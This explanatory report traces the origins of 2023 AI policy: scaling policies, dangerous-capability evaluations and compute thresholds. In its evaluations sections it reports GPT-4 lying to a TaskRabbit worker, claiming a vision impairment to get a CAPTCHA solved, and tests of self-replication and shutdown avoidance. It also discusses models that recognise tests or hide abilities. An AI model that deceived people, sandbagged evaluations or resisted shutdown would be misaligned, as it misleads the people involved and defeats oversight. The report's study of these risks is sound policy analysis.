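# AI policy after ChatGPT: which responses of 2023 used ideas prepared in advance, and how they fared

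## The 2023 policy window and how to trace where its ideas came from

AI policy, meaning the laws, official guidance and voluntary agreements through which governments steer the development and use of AI, already existed when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Dozens of countries had published national AI strategies, and the European Union had been working on an AI law since April 2021, but few governments had binding rules in force. Over the next thirteen months, the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, China and Italy all took action on the kind of system behind ChatGPT. How much of what they adopted had been worked out beforehand, and how much did officials improvise?

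### What the rules are about

A model is the part of an AI system that has learned from data. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. ChatGPT is a product built on a model, and the same model can be used in thousands of other products. The EU calls a model this versatile a general-purpose AI model.

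Developers set the weights by training, in which the computer makes a prediction, measures its error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly one addition or multiplication each). The legal thresholds concern this total, not FLOPS, which means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip.

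A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best existing ones. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. The term is relative, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today. Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do. A red-teamer might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent.

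### Thirteen months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | EU member states agree their position on the draft AI Act, with some duties for providers of general-purpose systems |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
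| 31 March | Italy's data protection authority announces a block on ChatGPT |
| 16 May | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks a US Senate panel to license powerful models |
| 30 May | Leading researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 13 July | China publishes interim rules for generative AI |
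| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November | Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration in England; the UK and US announce AI safety institutes the same week |
| 8 December | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |

The attention in 2023 came from a product launch rather than a disaster, and expert warnings gave it direction. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, points out that the opportunity came before most of the seriously harmful large-scale capabilities had appeared. This is unusual, since accidents and crises are the standard examples of events that push governments to act. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, cites research by Thomas Birkland in which the effect of even a dramatic event depended on existing public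 interest, how clear its causes and harms were, and whether organised groups were ready to use it. After ChatGPT, public interest was enormous and the groups were ready, but many of the gravest harms were still only predictions.

This probably gave people with proposals more opportunity to influence policy. After an oil spill, legislators know roughly what they want to prevent. In early 2023 they had to choose among privacy, jobs, disinformation, copyright and human extinction, and the choice of problem largely determined the remedy. Public attention guided that choice only in part. Signé reports a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff which found that attention to AI on social media led attention in the US Congress, but only when the discussion was about economics, not ethics.

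*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes safety as a leading concern of policymakers and developers in 2023. But by mid-2026 the US government opposed state regulation of frontier models, and the international summits had turned to investment and adoption, although new model capabilities had begun to revive official concern.

### Why ready proposals should win

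The best-known account of such moments comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied American federal politics for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years and often with no prospect of adoption. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Large changes become possible when the three streams meet during a brief policy window. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs do much of the joining, by attaching a proposal they already have to whatever problem has just caught the attention of those in power.

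On this account, people who prepared their proposals early have the advantage. Attention can shift in days, but a major proposal takes years to become workable and familiar to the people who must accept it. Once the window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Cairney (2018) builds his advice to reformers around that passage in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can exploit them. If this holds for AI, most of the 2023 measures should have come from proposals older than ChatGPT, and problems for which nobody had a proposal should have gone unanswered.

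Later research gives reasons to expect a messier result. Kingdon's evidence came from Washington, but Cairney's review shows that governments elsewhere import solutions already developed by another country or an international body, which shortens the wait for a usable idea. He also finds that policymakers often choose a vague solution to an ill-defined problem and work out the details later or not at all. Signé recounts how researchers after Kingdon separated the window in which a subject reaches the agenda from the window in which a government decides, because many subjects reach the agenda and go no further.

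The 2023 window, counted from ChatGPT's release to the EU agreement, lasted just over a year, which is a short time to write a statute but plenty to write a paper. A proposal first drafted in April could still be included in an order signed in October, in which case Kingdon's "too late" would be too strong.

### Sorting a policy by its features

Testing the prediction requires tracing each part of a policy separately, because one order may contain a definition from an old report, a reporting duty from a recent paper and a deadline that somebody chose the week before signing. An extreme example in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. The 900-page law began as a seven-page bill, introduced by Representative Charles Rangel, that proposed mortgage assistance for service personnel.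 Researchers had to compare texts section by section to find out where the health provisions came from.

Each feature of a policy then falls into one of four categories. It is a prepared idea if somebody published or drafted the proposal before 30 November 2022 in enough detail for an official to use. It is an idea written during the window if the first detailed version appeared after that date but before the measure that used it. An existing instrument is a law, power or official framework already in force, which an authority can apply without a new proposal, as Italy's regulator did with data protection law. Kingdon's three streams have no obvious place for existing instruments, but Signé notes that Michael Howlett and colleagues later added a stream for them. A feature is an improvised measure if it fits none of these categories and a search finds no earlier proposal. This last label is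 the least certain, because a single memo from a ministry's files could show that an earlier proposal existed.

Prepared ideas also differ in how much work they leave to the official who adopts them. A concept gives an aim and perhaps a type of tool, for example that governments should test powerful models before release. A worked-out design specifies who tests which models, how they do it, and what happens if a model fails. Draft legal text turns the design into clauses and definitions that a lawyer can defend. Narayanan and colleagues apply a related check to any proposal, asking why, what, who and how to govern. They call a proposal with a goal but no means of reaching it "merely an aspiration".

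In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 US federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. He found that their broad ethical statements often led to no specific solution, and that most of their concrete proposals served older aims such as research funding, access to data and a larger technical workforce. He suggested that privacy did better than inequality partly because officials could imagine a technical fix for it. The journal accepted his article on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT's launch. He predicted in it that people who could turn their ethical concerns into concrete proposals might find a willing audience.

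A disagreement about the EU's AI Act shows why it matters how fully an idea had been developed. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, gave the common account, in which it became clear after ChatGPT's release that the draft law did not address general-purpose AI. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, replies that the Future of Life Institute, where he works, had warned of the gap in August 2021, along with others. Uuk has the stronger case on that point, but a warning about a gap is less developed than a design for filling it, and by his own chronology the Parliament introduced its tiered rules for these models in June 2023.

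### Four kinds of evidence

Political scientists call this method process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, which differ in what passing or failing them implies about an explanation. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, while passing only keeps it under consideration. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, and failing weakens it only somewhat. Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, but it is rare in social science.

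An earlier date is a hoop test, a condition that is necessary but not sufficient. If nobody had proposed a policy feature before ChatGPT, it was not a prepared idea. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, allows one exception, for a decision-maker whose own idea had never come up before. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the earlier proposal shaped the policy, because officials can make a decision for other reasons and then pick an old proposal that suits it. An obscure paper that nobody in government had come across would also pass.

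Matching text is stronger evidence. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, compared nearly 1,000 leaked model bills from a business lobby with American state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They separated bills that shared the lobby's concepts from bills that shared its specific language, and estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from the lobby's proposals. A long run of identical wording, or an unusual number that appears in both documents, is close to conclusive evidence of borrowing, provided that the two did not both copy a third. It does not show that the borrowing changed the decision, because the legislator may have wanted the law anyway and copied the text to save drafting it. A proposal can also influence a law without leaving matching text, because government lawyers rewrite what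 others give them.

Even when the wording differs, the substance can be informative. Jacobs recommends checking whether the measure is designed as a believer in the idea would have designed it, especially in features that disadvantaged the decision-maker. George W. Bush's administration promoted its 2001 tax cuts partly as a quick stimulus, but most of the money came late and went to the wealthy, who were the least likely to spend it.

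A proposal reaches a measure through a carrier, meaning a person or organisation that brought it to the officials who drafted the measure. Jacobs takes his best example from Margaret Weir's history of Keynesian economics. Keynesians entered American agencies in the 1930s because political appointees there change quickly, but their position was never secure. The British Treasury kept them out until the Second World War, after which they were hard to remove. Policy followed the people in both countries, so Keynesian policy came early to the United States but was unsteady, and lasted in Britain once it arrived later. Such a pattern is persuasive unless politicians chose the expert to justify a decision they had already made. Another difficulty in AI policy is that some carriers are companies with money at stake. Signé cites research that calls the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs",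 active in all three of Kingdon's streams at once.

Participants' accounts of where a policy came from are easy to overrate, because officials like to say they acted on good ideas and advocates like to take credit for those ideas. Uuk helped to shape the EU provisions he writes about, so he is well informed but also has a stake in how they are seen. Anyone can check his dates against public documents, so they deserve more weight than his judgement of what mattered.

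Jacobs generally prefers private records from the time of the decision to later memoirs and interviews. In his own work on British pensions, he found an internal report in which civil servants rejected a plan to build up a pension fund, arguing that politicians could not resist spending it. Ministers had proposed the fund themselves, so the civil servants were probably not just writing what they thought ministers wanted. Few comparable files from 2023 are public yet.

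### Resemblance and dates

An idea can pass several of these tests and still have had no effect. Alastair Iain Johnston, whose study Jacobs discusses, asked why China had become more cooperative on arms control. Western experts had been promoting such cooperation, and many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes, much of it before the policy changed. The ideas came first, had a route to officials and resembled the new policy. Johnston nonetheless concluded that they had not caused the change, because China had mostly joined the agreements that placed few limits on its military and rejected those that would have constrained it.

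Still, ideas and interests can both help explain a policy. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorses work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations can both be true. A company may press for a rule both because it believes in it and because the rule would burden its competitors.

People can also misidentify sources by overlooking dates. Many of the papers now cited as sources of the 2023 measures appeared in the middle of that year, after the window had opened. Of the five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues examine, *Frontier AI Regulation*, an academic preprint, came out in July 2023. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, from three civil society groups, followed in August, and OpenAI's statement of its approach to frontier risk in October. OpenAI wrote that statement in response to a request from the British government before the Bletchley summit. A paper from mid-2023 may record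 older thinking, since researchers circulate drafts and talk to officials well before they publish, but showing this requires an earlier draft or a witness to the conversation.

The choice of cases can mislead as badly as the evidence within them. Jacobs warns that researchers who pick the decisions where ideas most likely mattered will overstate the influence of ideas in general, and he suggests choosing cases with a wide range of outcomes. For 2023, that means giving equal attention to the prepared proposals that governments did not take up, including those for new international institutions, because these should also have succeeded if preparation were enough.

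## Dangerous-capability evaluations and company scaling policies

At the end of 2022, AI developers routinely tested their models for racial and gender bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text, but they seldom ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. By late 2026, three American states had passed laws requiring the largest developers to assess such capabilities and publish how they do it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has similar provisions.

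### The GPT-4 tests

OpenAI began this work before ChatGPT. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and started recruiting outside experts to attack the model that same month, seven months before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published in March 2023, the company engaged more than 50 experts, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and disinformation. Those who tested the model on weapons questions found that it could sometimes save hours of research by finding obscure public information, but its multi-step instructions were often vague or wrong. Security specialists got it to explain flaws in short programs, but it was poor at writing attacks that exploited them.

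OpenAI conceded that the way it found experts probably favoured risks already prominent among academics and AI companies. This bias may have lasted, since weapons and cyberattacks are also central to all the American state frontier-model bills that CSIS compared in 2026.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, ran a more unusual test of whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help, by earning money, copying itself to other computers and avoiding shutdown. A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran any code the model wrote, returned the result and prompted it for the next step. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers gave it parts of these larger tasks, such as tricking a particular person with a phishing message, installing a language model on a new server,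 or hiring people online for small tasks.

In an exchange that became famous, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual labour, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals, the centre's testing team, later published a record of the episode, which shows that the testers had chosen the overall goal, supplied the TaskRabbit account and told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs by itself. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone in the course of a task, but not that it would have set out to do so.

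ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but its testing had two large gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), and it did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. *ARC Evals new report* describes the team's August 2023 test of the released version, which completed three more tasks than the early one. The team still thought it highly unlikely that, without fine-tuning, casual users could bring GPT-4 close to surviving independently.

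The exercise showed that a company would let outsiders look for catastrophic capabilities before a release, but OpenAI had published no rule for what it would do if ARC found that GPT-4 could replicate itself.

### From a test result to a decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, described how test results could govern a developer's decisions. Its 21 authors came from three leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic), ARC, universities and policy institutes. They separated tests of what a model can do from tests of its alignment, meaning whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and spreading copies of itself. They argued that a developer should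 treat a model as highly dangerous if it has the capabilities to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it acted against its makers' intentions. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In the paper's scheme, a developer first tests smaller models to forecast a larger one's capabilities, then tests the large model at intervals during training. A worrying result is grounds for delaying or pausing the run, changing the training method, or accepting a weaker model. The developer and outside auditors test the model again before release, and the developer then widens access gradually while watching for surprises. The paper recommended that governments track dangerous capabilities, fund the expansion of outside testing, require external audits and include the tests in deployment rules.

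The paper's acknowledgements thank participants in two events in February 2023, one of them a discussion of the paper's topic, so the argument was circulating within three months of ChatGPT's release. Parts of it were older. For the proposal that governments should track capabilities, the paper cites 2021 work by two of its authors, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark. The concept of testing for danger was therefore prepared in advance, and OpenAI was already practising a version of it, but the fuller design linking tests to decisions dates from 2023.

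### How a scaling policy works

In a scaling policy, a developer commits to following that design. The developer names the capabilities its present safeguards could not handle, says how it will check for them, and promises to stop if they appear before better safeguards are ready. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy on 19 September 2023.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but pose no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at least half the time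 on a set of tasks involved in surviving and replicating without human help. Anthropic counted whatever the model could do after extra work costing up to 1% as much as its training, because someone who stole the model could cheaply stop it from refusing harmful requests.

Anthropic promised to test for level 3 every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that treats better training methods as if they were additional computation. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units, so that the tests trigger at 10. A model that does not trigger them at 9 units is tested again at 36, where it triggers them while still short of 60. If the margin were smaller than the interval between tests, a model could become dangerous before its next test. This approach relies on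 knowing roughly where the danger begins, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model was able to do.

Each level had its own safeguards for training a model and for using it. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, including the company's own staff, leading experts had to spend many dozens of hours per subject attacking it without extracting information that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

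The last part set out when Anthropic would stop training. If a test raised an alarm and the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause and investigate. If the alarm was false, the company would improve its tests. If it was real, the company would not resume training until it had defined the next level and put its security in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause.

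The promise had limits from the start. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, and committed only to defining it before training a level 3 model. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

### How old the idea was

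Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the idea of responsible scaling policies in its announcement, and its chief executive did the same at the Bletchley summit, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. ARC Evals set out its own version on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), now published under the team's later name, METR. ARC Evals credited much of the content to Paul Christiano of ARC, who was also one of Shevlane's co-authors.

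Judging by these dates, the scaling policy was developed after ChatGPT opened the policy window, since the first detailed text appeared almost ten months after ChatGPT's release. An ARC draft from before December 2022 would change that conclusion, but Anthropic's policy described the framework as still "being developed" in September 2023. Kingdon warned that it is too late to start a proposal from scratch once a window is open. This case supports a weaker version of that warning, because the proposal was new but the people who wrote it had already run the tests it relied on and knew the companies that would have to adopt it.

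It also reached governments unusually fast. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting several parties on the idea, and a footnote cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, a press release from a California state senator, and a post by Anthropic. ARC Evals was describing its own influence, but it did so at the time, and readers could check the speech and the press release. It therefore probably helped bring the idea to Britain and California, the first two places to act on it.

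### Into summits and statutes

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and promoted what it called responsible capability scaling. The phrase is close enough to ARC's to suggest that the government borrowed it. Anthropic responded with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which urged all frontier developers to adopt policies like Anthropic's. OpenAI responded with its Preparedness Framework. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the framework governed decisions about releasing a model, whereas Anthropic's rules could also stop training.

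The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 20 companies that have signed them pledged to publish safety frameworks and to withhold models whose risks they judged unacceptable. CSIS ranks the text among the lightest it compared, probably because governments negotiated it with the firms in the weeks before the summit. But it spread the practice well beyond its inventors, and 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such frameworks by early 2026.

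American states then tried to make these policies law. SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, went much further than any company had. It would have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence. He commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 stressed transparency and proposed evaluation by independent experts. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed that year and has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 followed. All three laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and each requires a published safety framework. Their other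 requirements differ from SB 1047's and from one another's.

| Bill | Outcome | Outside audit | Full shutdown capability | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Required | Required | Yes |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use one | Not required | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use one | Not required | No |
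| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, July 2026 | Required | Not required | Yes |

California legislators added an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. An early version of the RAISE Act would have required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators dropped all three provisions. A scaling policy combines tests with a promise to stop. The states adopted the tests and the duty to publish but left the stopping rule to the companies.

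### Giving up the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first major revision, still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it widened the emergency exception so that the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause.

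The company's main reason was that if it stopped and others did not, less careful developers would lead the field and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A second reason was that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new level in testing, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

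In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund list other changes to the policy. Protecting model weights against theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry, and the policy no longer mentioned radiological and nuclear risks. But Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place and promised a significant effort to match competitors' more effective measures where the cost was comparable. It also committed to a public risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only internally, and to a list of safety goals with target dates. Williams and Freund came round to a mildly favourable view because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They worried that other companies would weaken their commitments too, without adopting the new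 reporting.

The rewrite is closer to the original design than it looks. In 2023 ARC Evals suggested that a developer could keep scaling if its rivals' conduct made stopping too dangerous, provided that it told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic can make such an admission in its risk reports. But ARC Evals also wanted the developer to have tried every alternative first, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic's lobbying falls short of what its own argument requires.

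The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four more revisions between April and July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current in early December. Some of the new goals have produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic set the system's target, which was to match or exceed all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined, and also judged whether the system had met it.

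### Models that recognise tests

Shevlane and colleagues identified a weakness in the method in 2023, warning that a model able to tell when it was being evaluated could behave well for that reason alone. A model that suspects a test is not necessarily cheating on it, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

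Underperformance on capability tests is dangerous because a scaling policy adds safeguards only when test results trigger them. A model that hid its abilities would therefore receive weaker protection than it needed. In its first policy, Anthropic anticipated this problem for level 4 models, which it thought might be able to conceal their abilities under some kinds of testing.

### Who writes the rules

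Critics charge that the companies in effect wrote the rules that now apply to them. CSIS's comparison supports much of this. The strictest state proposals failed, the ones close to existing company practice became law, and legislators removed outside evaluation when the industry opposed it. In a similar dispute over the EU code, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write it, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies have also scored poorly in outside assessments. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates their risk management, gave the top company 34%. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

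Scaling policies can be defended on the grounds that a non-profit drew up the format and a company adopted it, but control over amendments mattered more, as the lost promise to pause showed. METR's 2023 paper offered a stronger defence, calling voluntary policies a first step and a testbed for regulation, not a substitute for it. Developers could try out tests within months, and legislators could later draw on the results and hire people with experience. Shevlane and colleagues added that a company's own staff know a model and can examine it more deeply than outsiders, so internal testing has to continue under any system. The state laws partly support the testbed argument, since legislators did build on company practice, though mostly on the parts that companies had already accepted.

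In April 2026, Anthropic gave only vetted organisations access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The company had dropped its promise to pause two months earlier, which suggests that its restraint did not depend on that promise. But as CSIS points out, no authority could have compelled the decision, and another developer might have released the model.

In the United States, outside checks on developers are still voluntary, except under the Illinois law. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies had agreed to let a federal body evaluate their models before release. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also provided for a yearly outside review of whether the company had kept its main procedural commitments. It required independent review of a risk report only if the model was exceptionally capable and the company had heavily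 redacted the report. Anthropic argued that there were no well-established organisations to do more. Williams and Freund replied that committing to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

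## Compute thresholds as a legal trigger

Legislators who want developers to test dangerous models have to specify which models those are, preferably before anyone builds them. In 2023 the US and the EU both did this by setting a threshold for training compute, and American states later did the same. The US executive order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU set it at 10^25, a tenth as high.

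### From measurement to regulation

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 study better known as *AI and Compute*, helped make training compute a familiar statistic. The researchers estimated how many operations were used to train well-known AI systems and found that the largest totals had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012. They chose compute because it was "unusually quantifiable", whereas progress in algorithms and data was hard to track. If a paper described its model fully, they counted the additions and multiplications. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually a third. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system, the results of the two methods differed by about 7%. OpenAI advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, but did not suggest a legal limit.

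In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave regulators a reason to care about training compute when they found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls smoothly as compute grows. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Practical skills improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could barely add or multiply until the ability jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator can therefore expect a model trained with ten times the compute to be better, but won't know which skills will improve.

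The means of counting compute existed well before ChatGPT. Governments had also begun to control computing power, most visibly through the American restrictions of October 2022 on selling advanced chips to China. A rule about individual training runs needed more work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) set out how a government might enforce one. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded run could have produced the saved weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Shavit listed a duty to report large training runs among the rules this system could support, but he wrote the threshold as "X FLOPs" and left the number to later research.

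Two proposals in July 2023 came closer to what governments adopted. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) asked governments to register every large model somewhat more capable than GPT-4. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. They suggested housing the American registry in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and thought existing federal law might be enough to begin. They presented registration as a way for officials to learn what companies were building before deciding on stricter rules.

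President Biden's order of October 2023 resembled this plan in requiring companies to report to the government on models beyond GPT-4's scale, and in having the Commerce Department define which models counted. But it did not ban the use of unreported models. The resemblance is only weak evidence of borrowing, because a reporting duty is a fairly obvious idea.

### Who chose the numbers

The best clue to where the American figure came from is in the other July proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*. In it, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) considered how a law might identify models that could turn out to be dangerous. One simple approach would be to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, though they made no definite recommendation. They also raised the possibility of exempting every model below that figure, so that academics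 and small companies would know the rules did not apply to them.

A presidential order used the same number, 10^26 operations, three months later, but the match is not strong evidence of borrowing because the number is so round. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the order's threshold arbitrary and says GPT-4 reportedly took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who wanted a threshold above GPT-4 and thought in powers of ten would have chosen 10^26 without reading a paper. It is still unknown which official chose the number, and on whose advice.

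The order set the figure as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) that experts did not know how to write one.

There is even less evidence about why the EU chose its threshold. The European Commission's 2021 draft contained no compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a technical study for the Commission's research centre, says only that negotiators "likely" set 10^25 to cover the most advanced models of the time. That fits the rumoured figure for GPT-4, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The EU threshold therefore applied to the best existing models, while the American one applied only to their successors. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea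 and Finn, 2026) notes that neither jurisdiction explained its number.

On this evidence, the idea of measuring compute was prepared in advance, but the legal threshold of 10^26 was written during the window. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Neither Shavit's paper nor the definitions discussed by Anderljung and colleagues included this lower threshold, so it may have been improvised.

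Officials have since used the same few powers of ten for quite different purposes.

| Training compute | Where it appears | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | US executive order, 2023 | Reporting on models trained mainly on biological data |
| 10^23 | US Treasury rule, 2025 | Notification of some investments in Chinese AI |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines, July 2025 | Whether a model is likely to count as general-purpose |
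| 10^24 | US Treasury rule, 2025 | Ban on some investments in Chinese AI trained mainly on biological data |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| 10^25 | US Treasury rule, 2025 | Ban on some investments in other Chinese AI |
| 10^26 | US executive order, 2023 | Reporting on all other models |
| 10^26 | California and New York laws | Which models count as frontier models |

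Even the EU's lowest compute threshold changed during drafting. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the final guidelines with a working paper from earlier that year, in which the proposed threshold was 10^22.

### Calculating a model's compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

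Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

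6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of the same size. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation for Llama gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

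The second method starts from the hardware. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a typical rate, the chips would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A regulator can compare the two estimates and has reason to ask questions if they differ widely.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used the hardware method to estimate the cost of reaching each threshold. He assumed H100 chips rented at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their top speed and calculating with 8-bit numbers. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the American threshold of 10^26 operations takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69.4 million. He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the estimate to $104 million for the American threshold and $10.4 million for the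 European one.
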